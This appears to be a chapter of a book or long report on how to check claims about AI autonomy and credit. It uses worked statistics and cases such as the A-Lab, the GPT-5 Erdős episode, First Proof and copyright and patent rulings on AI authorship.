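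A single human intervention can shape much of the work that follows. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a research programme on neural network design. Before the third phase, people asked the agent for bolder hypotheses and gave five example directions. The agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five. The paper acknowledges that this intervention shaped the research but maintains that the agent selected its own hypotheses. These descriptions can both be accurate, but someone who read only the second would credit the agent with directions that people had suggested.

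*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a single figure for human involvement:

> human-intervention rate = mandatory human gates / consequential decisions

A gate is a point where the system must wait for a person. If a workflow contains 40 consequential decisions and two gates, the rate of gates per decision is 5%. The rate is reasonable for comparing two versions of one system, but it would miss the suggestion about copper because nobody had planned for it. As with the hospital scheduler, a developer could also change the rate by counting smaller decisions.

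Hours of unattended operation are another incomplete measure. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that reporting only these hours can hide the work people do to obtain and assess a result. A robot might run alone for 60 hours after engineers spent a month building the apparatus, and chemists might then need a week to confirm what it made.

The software should write the log automatically wherever it can, because people forget small acts of help. The log can still miss help given by telephone or in person, so a checker should compare it with shift rotas, message histories and invoices. Payment records are useful even when a company defines an intervention narrowly, because it still has to pay the people who help, as Presto did with its off-site workers.

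### Changing the operator and withdrawing the help

The people who build a system often help it without noticing. They know which requests confuse it, which warnings to ignore and when to restart it. Testing the system with a second operator who had no part in building it can show how much this knowledge contributes. The operator should get the written instructions and a set of tasks, but no contact with the builders. If the builders succeed on 18 tasks out of 20 and the newcomer on 9 comparable ones, the claimant shouldn't attribute the builders' success rate to the machine alone. Letting the newcomer practise on other tasks first makes the comparison fairer, since some of their failures may come from being new to the equipment.

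The most direct check is to compare the system's results with and without human help. The checker randomly assigns tasks to two groups and allows help in only one. Suppose the system succeeds on 36 of 40 tasks with help. If it also succeeds on 35 of 40 without help, people contributed little to the success rate, even if they were busy. If it succeeds on only 6, most of its successes depended on help. The SEC found that Presto's first version could not process orders without people, so it would have scored zero without help.

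Nobody should withdraw human help from a driverless car in traffic to test it, but a company can do so in a simulator or on a closed track. It can also have the car record, before the human assistant's answer arrives, what it would do without help, and later compare that plan with what the car did. This comparison works only when the car has a plan of its own, and a car that would have waited forever has in effect failed the test.

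### How many clean runs are enough

A log with no interventions can show that a machine produced one result without help during the run. A claim about how often the system needs help requires many more runs.

Let *p* be the share of runs in which the system needs help. The chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit on *p*, we look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

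> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 runs without human help, the upper limit on the share of runs that need help is 3/30, or 10% (the exact formula gives 9.5%). A system that needed help in one run out of ten would still get through 30 runs without it about 4% of the time.

The 3/*n* shortcut works poorly when *n* is very small. For Aletheia's three clean exchanges on eigenweights, the exact upper limit is 63%, while the shortcut gives a useless 100%.

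| Claim about the share of runs needing help | Runs required with no interventions | Runs required with one intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

So a claim of "under 1%" needs about 300 clean runs. One intervention doesn't refute it, but raises the requirement to 473.

Refuting an exaggerated claim is much quicker. If people must enter 70% of orders, the chance of seeing five in a row without their help is about 0.2%. Someone who could watch the screens of Presto's off-site workers would have seen them entering orders within minutes. Nate's investor saw a successful purchase but couldn't see whether a person had completed it, and watching a thousand more purchases the same way wouldn't have revealed that.

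These calculations hold only if the runs resemble those the claim is about, one run doesn't affect the next, and the log is complete. Three hundred repetitions of one easy task would not support a claim about difficult tasks. If the log records only half of the interventions, 300 runs with no recorded intervention support a limit of 2% instead of 1%.

The claimant must also set the number of runs in advance. A system that needs help in one run out of ten will take about 226 runs, on average, to complete 30 in a row without help. A company that restarts its count after every intervention can therefore wait for such a streak and report only that.

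### What a published prompt settles

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) discloses more about what people did than most announcements do. Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a target protein, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. The success rate ranged from 22% to 35%, depending on the model and setup. Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as typical.

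Anthropic states that it gave Claude no scientific, technical or operational guidance after the start. People still helped, mostly by giving permission or doing upkeep. They approved requests such as network access, fixed infrastructure problems outside the sessions, and ordered the designs from the laboratories.

It also published the starting prompt, which is roughly 30,000 tokens, or perhaps 22,000 words. A protein designer can read what people told Claude and look for a recommended method or a hint about a particular target, whereas most announcements leave readers to guess. The prompt also helps readers interpret the phrase "minimal human involvement", which Anthropic applies only to what happened beyond the information in the prompt, because a prompt that long can contain a great deal of expertise.

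Anthropic is also fairly open about the denominator in its announcement. It chose 16 targets and explains that it left one out because the laboratory data were inconclusive. It asked for 30 designs per target, and the 1,320 designs tested make exactly 44 batches of 30, as we would expect if nobody removed weak designs before testing.

The prompt can't show what happened after Claude received it. The announcement doesn't give the number of approvals or mention whether anyone refused a request. Claude was also connected to Slack and Gmail, so a complete log would have to include any messages it received there. Nothing suggests that anyone sent it advice, but the prompt alone can't rule that out. Anthropic's description implies only about 20 sessions, so even if none of them included scientific guidance, the upper limit on how often such a session needs it would be about 14%.

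It is also unclear how much of the success came from the prompt. Claude used specialist protein-design models that other people had built, and the typical success rate of 10% to 15% comes from a public database, not from a trial in which experts had the same targets, computing power and instructions. Anthropic could repeat the campaign with a one-paragraph prompt and compare the success rates. An outside team could act as a second operator and run the same comparison, but it would need Anthropic's permission to use the stronger of the two models, and up to 12,500 hours of specialised processor time for each session that covers all the targets at once.

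## Checking whether the answer was already available

A system can work for a day without human help and still return an answer that somebody else found years ago. This is retrieval if the system took the answer from a source, and rediscovery if it worked the answer out without access to the earlier version. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, just as a teacher who sees only the formula for the area of a circle can't tell whether a pupil derived it or copied it.

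Whether a machine retrieves a known result or rediscovers it, the result isn't new, but only retrieval undermines the claim that the machine worked it out. Kepler's law was more than 350 years old when BACON rediscovered it, but the program still had to work it out from the table of data.

### How an existing answer reaches the machine

A language model may have learned the answer from its training data. It can write out a published proof without naming the source, and nothing in the run will reveal it. Dates sometimes rule this out. A model whose training data ends in March can't have learned a proof from a paper that first appeared that June, but the paper's author may have described the proof in a talk or a draft the year before.

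The system may also find the answer by searching the web during the run. This is the easiest route to check, because the software can save every page it opens.

A person can give the answer away in the prompt, often without meaning to. Asking the machine to "find a counterexample" reveals that the statement is false, which mathematicians may have taken years to suspect. Asking it to "prove that the limit is 2/3" reveals more than asking it to "find the limit".

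Finally, people may believe a problem is unsolved because nobody has searched properly for a solution. A list of open problems includes only what its maintainer knows. The solution may be in a paper from another field, a paper in another language, or one whose author never realised that it settled the problem. Several of the correct answers in Aletheia's run on 700 Erdős problems were already in the literature.

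### The A-Lab's 41 materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is a robotic laboratory that mixes powders, heats them and identifies the products with X-rays. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The targets came from computer predictions. Software trained partly on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, and other software interpreted the X-ray patterns.

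A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reviewed the A-Lab's results for each product. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than in the predicted structures.

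If the crystal were a chessboard, the predicted compound would have one metal on all the black squares and another on all the white ones, while the known compound would have the same two metals scattered at random. Both have the same chemical formula, but the ordered arrangement usually adds extra peaks to the X-ray pattern, so a powder without those peaks is probably the disordered version. The critics found that the A-Lab's automatic analysis was not reliable enough to make such distinctions.

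Ceder replied that the work was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. That is a reasonable defence of the robotics, but it doesn't justify the word "new". If the critics are right, many of the powders weren't the intended compounds either.

The A-Lab made a powder without copying anybody's answer, but its software misidentified the powder. A literature search for the predicted compound would have found nothing, because nobody had reported the ordered version. A checker therefore has to search for what the machine actually produced, which may differ from what the claimant reports.

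### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

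Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, apologised and confirmed that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the literature. He still thought this was valuable, because searching the mathematical literature is hard. Days earlier, Bubeck had described a similar find accurately, writing that the model had discovered that a problem listed as open was solved twenty years before.

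The confusion came partly from the verb "find", which can mean either looking something up or working it out. Weil could accurately have said that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's database listed as open. Bloom could then update his website, and other mathematicians could stop working on problems that somebody had already solved.

AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open, such as the unit distance problem, and in August 2026 Anthropic wrote that decades-old Erdős problems were being solved at a rate of several a month. The October 2025 episode is therefore a good reason to ask who searched the literature for a later claim, and when, rather than to dismiss the claim.

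### The enzyme system that resembles CRISPR

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The search used about 950 Claude agents and took 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They picked 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. ART, the system Anthropic announced, consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. ART's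 function is unknown, and nobody has shown that it edits genes.

Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. Its claim to novelty concerned the repeats and the partner gene.

Anthropic said in its announcement that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points out that the company's technical report gives people a larger role. The report describes a first phase in which the agents searched without human intervention and delivered their reports to human reviewers, and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had been "mostly, though not entirely" autonomous in finding the system. So "autonomously" may suit the step in which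 an agent noticed the repeats, but it does not describe all the work that Anthropic reported on ART.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had made the discovery first. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. The team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre also kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account.

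Mestre told the Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later models. But he did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and he told CNN he could not demonstrate that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work" describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny found no evidence in the published reporting that settles the matter.

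The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic's statement was about published work, and Mestre's team had published nothing. Both groups were examining enzymes from the same kind of virus, so they could have noticed the same repeats independently. If they did, Anthropic would have to drop any suggestion that Claude noticed the pattern first, since Mestre's team did, but it could still claim that an agent noticed it unaided.

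More evidence could narrow the dispute. Mestre could give dated drafts to a neutral biologist, who would compare them with the agents' reports. The starting prompt would show whether Anthropic's scientists had told the agents to look for reverse transcriptases or for repeats beside them, which would be a substantial hint. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems", so calling a few specialists before the announcement might also have helped. He may have been including the repeats, or he may have meant only the enzymes that earlier studies had described.

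### Problems whose answers nobody has published

The strongest remedy is to choose a problem whose solution someone has found but not yet published. The machine can then search the whole internet without finding the answer, and a judge can compare its work with the unpublished solution.

In *First Proof*, eleven mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of about five pages or less (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They published the questions on 5 February 2026 and put the answers online in encrypted form, promising to release them on 13 February. They had first tried about twenty candidate questions on commercial AI models and kept a question only if the models didn't find an earlier answer that its author had missed.

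This screening carried a small risk because the AI companies stored the questions for a time. Abouzaid and colleagues turned off data sharing and kept their answers private, so a company could have learned the questions in advance but not the answers.

The rules required the AI to work autonomously, meaning no person could supply mathematical ideas or content, or help it isolate the core of the problem. The organisers asked participants to share full transcripts but did not verify anyone's claim of autonomy, so participants had to decide for themselves what help the rule allowed.

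*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Google DeepMind team interpreted autonomy. Suppose a reviewer asks the AI to clarify one step of a proof, and the AI repairs the step. The reviewer has supplied no mathematics, but knowing which step to ask about takes expertise. The team avoided this difficulty by not interacting with Aletheia after giving it a problem. They pasted in each question unchanged and passed the output through a checking prompt they had written beforehand.

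They did choose between outputs. Two versions of Aletheia, built on different Gemini models, attempted every problem, and the team used its own expertise to name a preferred solution for each. Neither version answered problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. On the others, the experts they consulted judged the answers as follows:

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
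| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

The team's main result was six correct answers out of ten. Version A alone would have scored four and version B five, so choosing between them added one or two correct answers. Feng and colleagues disclose this and say that choosing the best of several attempts can give "a potentially huge performance advantage". Some of the experts also had ties to Google.

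The team e-mailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the official answers came out. Without that e-mail, nobody outside Google could have ruled out that Aletheia had read the answers first. Problem 7 is the most striking of the six, because a book had listed it as open before one of the organisers and two colleagues solved it.

OpenAI entered an internal model, and experts judged about five of its answers correct, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that staff had given the model no proof ideas. But they had asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them, and had passed text between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems they had also chosen the best of a few attempts. Pachocki acknowledged that the method left a lot to be desired. The method may fit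 the wording of the rule, but the DeepMind team decided to avoid help such as an expert's request to expand a particular step, so the five answers produced with that help are not directly comparable to the six produced without it.

### Later rounds of First Proof

In June 2026 the organisers removed most of this uncertainty by running the tests themselves. They gave each system ten new problems, one attempt and 24 hours, with no further interaction (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They used only publicly accessible models and published the logs. Referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy in this round as "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in February. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems.

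The organisers dropped two candidate problems before the test because the answers followed too easily from existing literature. In one case, an AI model found a reference that the problem's author had apparently overlooked. Experts can therefore be wrong about what is already available, even in their own specialty.

An unpublished answer may also closely resemble a published one. Richard Schwartz contributed a geometry problem similar to one he had already solved in print. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting his earlier proof. Several of the solutions borrowed his phrasing, sometimes line by line, along with terms such as "bends" and the labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism.

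The systems had still done some work of their own, because the published proof didn't answer the new question as it stood. "Solved an unpublished problem" is true of their work, but "adapted Schwartz's published proof to a related problem" is much more informative. Other solutions were more independent. On a problem about random processes, one system's approach differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

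By October the best score had risen to nine out of ten. First Proof (2026) reports that this score came from ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several commercial models many times and checks their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems when the organisers tested it directly. Astra cost $36 to run and ProofCouncil cost $1,888. No person helped during the runs, and between them the systems solved all ten problems.

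The referees in this round also scored how well each solution credited earlier work. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that both systems had web search turned on. The answers were unpublished, so the systems couldn't have looked them up, but they could have found related papers. Without proper citations, a reader can't tell how much of a solution came from those papers.

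First Proof tests only whether a machine can prove a statement that people have already formulated. The mathematicians chose the question and knew that a fairly short proof existed, whereas a researcher facing an open problem can't be sure of that. Each set of problems can be used only once, because the organisers publish the answers afterwards. They plan another round for January 2027.

If no fresh problem is available, a tester can hide the old answer. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes tests in which the developers masked existing proofs of the problems and, in one setup, let the model use tools but not the internet. These measures keep the model from looking up a proof during the run, but it could still recall one it learned in training.

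### Searching for an earlier answer

Someone outside the claimant's team should do the literature search, preferably a specialist who gains nothing from the result. The searcher should record the date, databases, search terms and languages. The search has to cover what the system actually produced as well as what it was meant to produce, as the A-Lab case showed. An AI model is a good assistant for this work, since GPT-5 did well at finding forgotten papers in October 2025.

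If a search finds nothing, that supports saying "we found no earlier answer by 1 December", but not "no earlier answer exists". Asking several specialists can turn up unpublished work that people in the field know about, such as Mestre's, which no search of journals would have found.

The checker should then search the prompts and every page the system opened for the answer, its key formula and any unusual terms. The prompts include standing instructions, uploaded files and anything saved from earlier conversations. To check whether the answer may have been in the training data, the checker can compare the earlier answer's publication date with the model's training cutoff, or ask the developer to search the data. If the checker can do neither, the accurate entry is "unknown".

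Changing the problem slightly can provide indirect evidence of whether a system remembered the answer. Suppose a published paper gives the best way to arrange tiles on a board of 8 by 8 squares, and a system produces the same arrangement. The checker can ask for the best arrangements on boards of 9 by 11 and 10 by 13, which the paper doesn't cover. If the system fails on those, or returns a version of the 8 by 8 arrangement that doesn't fit, it probably remembered the original answer. Success is weaker evidence that the system found the original answer itself, because it could also have learned a general method from the paper.

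Finally, the checker should compare the result with the closest earlier one and mark what they share. Two people who solve the same problem may need the same key idea, so a shared idea proves little. Shared accidents, such as the same misprint or arbitrary labels, are better evidence of copying. If someone chose four different letters at random to label four objects, the chance of matching Schwartz's labels would be 1 in 358,800. Mathematicians don't choose letters at random, and B and T might abbreviate "bottom" and "top", so a coincidence is more likely than that. Still, the labels and the borrowed phrasing together leave little doubt about where those solutions came from. A neutral biologist could look for the same kind of match between Mestre's drafts and the reports from Claude's agents.

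If the checker finds an earlier answer but no sign that the system had access to it, the claimant should stop calling the result new but can still claim autonomy. The corrected claim might read: "The system proved this theorem without access to the 1987 proof, which we found afterwards." Every correct answer in First Proof is a rediscovery of this kind, since a mathematician had solved each problem before any machine received it.

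## Checking claims that understate the machine's part

When a claimant gives a machine too much credit, someone who has lost out may object, as Robbie Barrat did over the Belamy portrait and Mestre did over the enzyme system. Complaints are rare when a claimant gives a machine too little credit, because the machine cannot object and the people who know what it did often gain by keeping quiet. A checker therefore has to look for evidence of the machine's work.

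Copyright disputes are a good place to start because applicants have to put their account of the work in writing.

### Thaler and Allen

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Office refused because no human had created the picture.

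In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the court looked at how the rest of the Act treats authors. They can own property, their copyright usually lasts for their lifetime plus 70 years, their widows and children inherit certain rights, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. The court did not treat any one of these as essential. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, counted as authors even when the law barred them from owning copyrights. But the court concluded that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026), so the ruling stands.

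Nobody in the case tested whether the Creativity Machine had worked alone. The Copyright Office took Thaler's word for it. In the district court, Thaler argued for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI" and the work therefore had a human author. The courts wouldn't consider this argument because he had not raised it at the Office, where he had repeatedly said that an AI generated the picture autonomously. The judgment settles how US law treats a picture that a machine made alone, but it isn't evidence that a machine made this picture alone.

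Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. His copyright application named him as the sole author and didn't mention AI. The US Copyright Office knew about Midjourney only because the prize had made national news. When it asked for his prompts, Allen refused to provide them, but he described them in general terms and said he had entered prompts at least 624 times.

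The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a legal brief that argues one side, explains why this didn't persuade the Office. The Office argues that prompts convey ideas, while copyright protects only the expression of ideas. A collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts does not become the painter. Effort doesn't count either, and the Office treats the 624 prompts as evidence against Allen, since a person who controlled the result would not need so many.

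Allen has compared Midjourney to a camera. The Office replied that the Supreme Court protected a photograph in 1884 because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. The Office found nothing equivalent in Allen's description of his prompts.

But the Office's account of his choices seems too simple. Each prompt returned four images, so Allen had at least 2,496 to choose from, and picking one amounts to about 11.3 bits of selection. The brief says he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again, but it also says he used a "variations" feature, which makes four new images similar in style and composition to a chosen one. Someone who does this repeatedly can steer a picture, much as a pigeon breeder steers a line of birds. The images and prompts would show how many times Allen did this, so his refusal to share the prompts is hard to understand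 if he wanted credit for them.

Allen also changed the picture in Photoshop, and the Office accepted that he had added some authorship. The Office says he could probably have registered the work if he had disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image, but he declined to. He sued, and on 25 August 2025 he asked the court to rule in his favour without a trial, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. In January 2026 the Office asked for a ruling in its own favour, also without a trial. As of June 2026, Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* listed no ruling.

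The term "sole author" understated Midjourney's part, whatever the court decides about ownership. According to the brief, the generated image remained "in substantial form" in the final work, but nothing in the application indicated this.

### How the law shapes the story

The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone did not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, at least with the technology then available. People can still own what they add. If an artist feeds in her own drawing and it remains visible in the result, she keeps her rights in the drawing. She can also own her changes to the output and her selection and arrangement of several outputs. The Office had already decided in 2023 that the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* qualified for protection as an arrangement of words and pictures, but that the pictures from Midjourney did not.

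These distinctions give applicants a reason to choose their verbs carefully. Someone who clicked "generate" forty times and kept six pictures will do better to say she "selected and arranged" them than to say she prompted them. Both may be true, but a checker should ask to see the arrangement and judge how much arranging she did.

Noti-Victor (2025) argues in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* that copyright law gives producers a financial reason to hide AI's role, in addition to their fear that audiences will think less of the work. He describes how the director of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* said in 2023 that AI had generated the visuals in its opening credits. After a public outcry, the response was that AI was "just one tool" among many that the artists had used. The second statement is consistent with the first but makes the AI's part sound much smaller.

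Applicants who relied most on AI have the strongest incentive to understate it. The Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI, and that a disclaimer can be brief. An applicant who makes one gives up only the machine-made part. That is very little for a novelist who used AI to draft two pages, but nearly the whole work for someone whose picture came almost entirely from Midjourney. Noti-Victor notes that registrations mentioning AI are public and easy to search, so a checker can compare what a producer told the Office with what it told the press.

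Patent law leaves less room for a partial answer because an application has to name an inventor. Thaler tested this with DABUS, an AI system he credited with inventing a food container and an emergency light. US courts rejected DABUS as an inventor, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision* reported at the time that South Africa's patent office was the only one not to have rejected DABUS as an inventor. The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in 2023, and India's patent office did so more recently, according to the IP Helpdesk's *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026).

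Thaler then tried naming himself as the inventor. In the UK he argued that he had caused the inventions to be made, and he lost again in 2025, as his supporters at the Artificial Inventor Project acknowledge. But Digital Policy Alert's *Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled on inventor designation for AI-generated patent invention* reports that in June 2025 the court refused to accept DABUS as the inventor but let the application go forward with Thaler named instead, because he had made an intellectual contribution by working with the system's output. The two countries reached different results for the same machine and owner, so the name on a patent is poor evidence of who or what made the invention.

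A German ruling comes close to penalising applicants for being open about an AI's role. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Inventorship*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an applicant must name a human inventor even when AI helped to find the invention. The applicant may not name a person on the form and also ask for the description to state that an AI generated the invention. The court did accept a form that named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS, so an applicant can still mention the machine on the form if the wording presents a person as the inventor.

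In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI. Under the 2024 guidance, a person had to have contributed significantly to the invention, according to a test that courts had developed for human co-inventors. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The older test now applies only when there is more than one human inventor.

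Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the AI returns a structure that works. If she says the AI gave her the finished molecule, she may have no inventor to name and therefore no patent. This gives her a reason to say instead that she recognised the structure as the answer and settled on it, since she may then present herself as having conceived it. The patent office ordinarily presumes that the people named on an application are the correct inventors.

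Ryan Abbott, who argued Thaler's copyright appeal, complained early, in *The Artificial Inventor Project* (2019), that the patent system encourages people to list themselves falsely as inventors. He argued that the public should know how an invention came about. In an article published by WIPO (2019), the UN agency for intellectual property, he added that a person who had only handed a problem to an AI would then rank equally with a real inventor. Abbott doesn't show how often people falsely list themselves, and cases that go undetected would be hard to count. But his description of the incentive is convincing even to someone who rejects his remedy of naming the machine.

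### Whose claim the law is judging

In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Ginsburg and Budiardjo argue that disputes over computer authorship are about the claims of people, and that asking whether a computer can be an author is the wrong question. They say an author has to conceive a work, by forming a detailed creative plan, and control its execution. They give the example of the Little Prince, who doesn't become the author of a drawing by telling a stranded pilot to draw him a sheep. He might have shared authorship with the pilot if he had specified the colour, length and curl of the fleece, the roundness of the body and the openness of the eyes.

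Ginsburg and Budiardjo compare machines to a secretary taking dictation. The secretary writes every word but isn't an author, because she acts within the author's instructions. They call today's machines "faithful agents" of the people who design or use them. The author may then be the designer, the user or both. If neither contributed enough, the work has no author.

This approach explains why Thaler and Allen were both refused copyright registration despite making opposite claims about the machine's part. Thaler disclaimed any human contribution, and the Office thought that Allen's contribution to the Midjourney image consisted of ideas. Neither decision required measuring what the machine had done.

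Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Can machines be authors* (2019) objects to the idea of the faithful agent, arguing that a machine's automated decisions make the output unpredictable and so break the causal link between the people and the work. Ginsburg and Budiardjo answer that even a surprising output results from a process that some person designed. That seems right about causation but less convincing about who conceived the work. Midjourney's developers designed the process but didn't plan an opera scene, while Allen, who says he planned one, didn't draw it. Since Ginsburg and Budiardjo allow for works without an author, they and their critic could agree that such a picture has none.

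They would still disagree about what happened, and on this point the objection has become stronger since 2019. Levent Alpöge himself says that Claude suggested the length of a chain of constructions central to the Riemann proof. If part of the plan came from the model, "faithful agent" describes the model poorly. Zeilinger makes a broader case from digital art, where he sees creative agency as spread across artists, software and data. In *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, Motoarcă argues that existing authorship law supports treating the AI as the owner of the works it produces, if anyone owns them, though he would leave them in the public domain for now.

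We can use Ginsburg and Budiardjo's question to decide who owns a work and still reject their answer as a description of who made it. A checker who assumed that every machine was a faithful agent would always record the machine's contribution as zero, so the method itself would understate the machine's part.

### A band with no members, and three kinds of byline

In June 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify with two albums of mellow 1970s-style rock, and it soon had more than a million monthly listeners. Its profile named four members, but nobody could find any trace of them outside the band's own pages. The streaming service Deezer flagged the music as AI-generated. In July the official profile changed to describe the band as a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction".

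Much of the evidence that circulated in between was worthless because it came from an impostor. An account on X that claimed to speak for the band angrily denied using AI. The man who ran the account, calling himself Andrew Frelon, then told *Rolling Stone* that the band had used the music generator Suno. He later admitted that he had no connection with the band. A checker has to establish who is making a claim before giving it any weight.

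The corrected profile is also vague. It says the music was composed and voiced "with the support of" AI, which could mean that a songwriter wrote the tunes and a machine sang them, or that somebody typed a one-sentence prompt and uploaded the result. The invented members were a deception, and the later wording may still understate the machine's part.

Mathematicians are arguing more openly about authorship. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) describes three conventions. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for people. Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, and OpenAI signs papers as a company.

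People who leave AI off a byline often say, as publishers do, that a machine can't take responsibility. In *Big Tech is wrong*, Moruzzi adds that producing something isn't enough to make anyone its author. If she knocked over paint in a warehouse, nobody would call her the author of the splash on the floor, although Jackson Pollock is the author of a painting that might look similar.

A mathematician can hold that an AI cannot be an author and still write "the AI found the proof of Lemma 4" in the paper. The Aletheia papers take this approach, listing humans as authors and publishing a record of what the system did. Denying an AI authorship is honest when readers can find out what it contributed, but becomes concealment when used as a reason to leave that contribution out.

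Even a paper that discloses the machine's part can mislead people who see only its byline, as a hiring committee may when it reads a list of publications. The other two conventions don't solve this. An "OpenAI" byline identifies who is responsible but not how the company's staff and its model divided the work, and "Claude" in a list of authors doesn't show whether the model supplied the main idea or tidied a calculation.

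### The nominal reviewer

Organisations can also present a machine's work as a person's. The bank clerk who confirmed 400 loan rejections in a shift was a nominal reviewer, someone whose presence changes the legal description of a process but not its results.

In the SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed one way of avoiding Article 22's limits on solely automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a person a poor score, and a lender then refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the lender couldn't provide one because it didn't know how the score worked.

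After this judgment, a company can't rely on just having a human at the end of the process. European data protection authorities had already said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the court did not set a numerical threshold for strong reliance, so somebody still has to measure how strong the reliance is.

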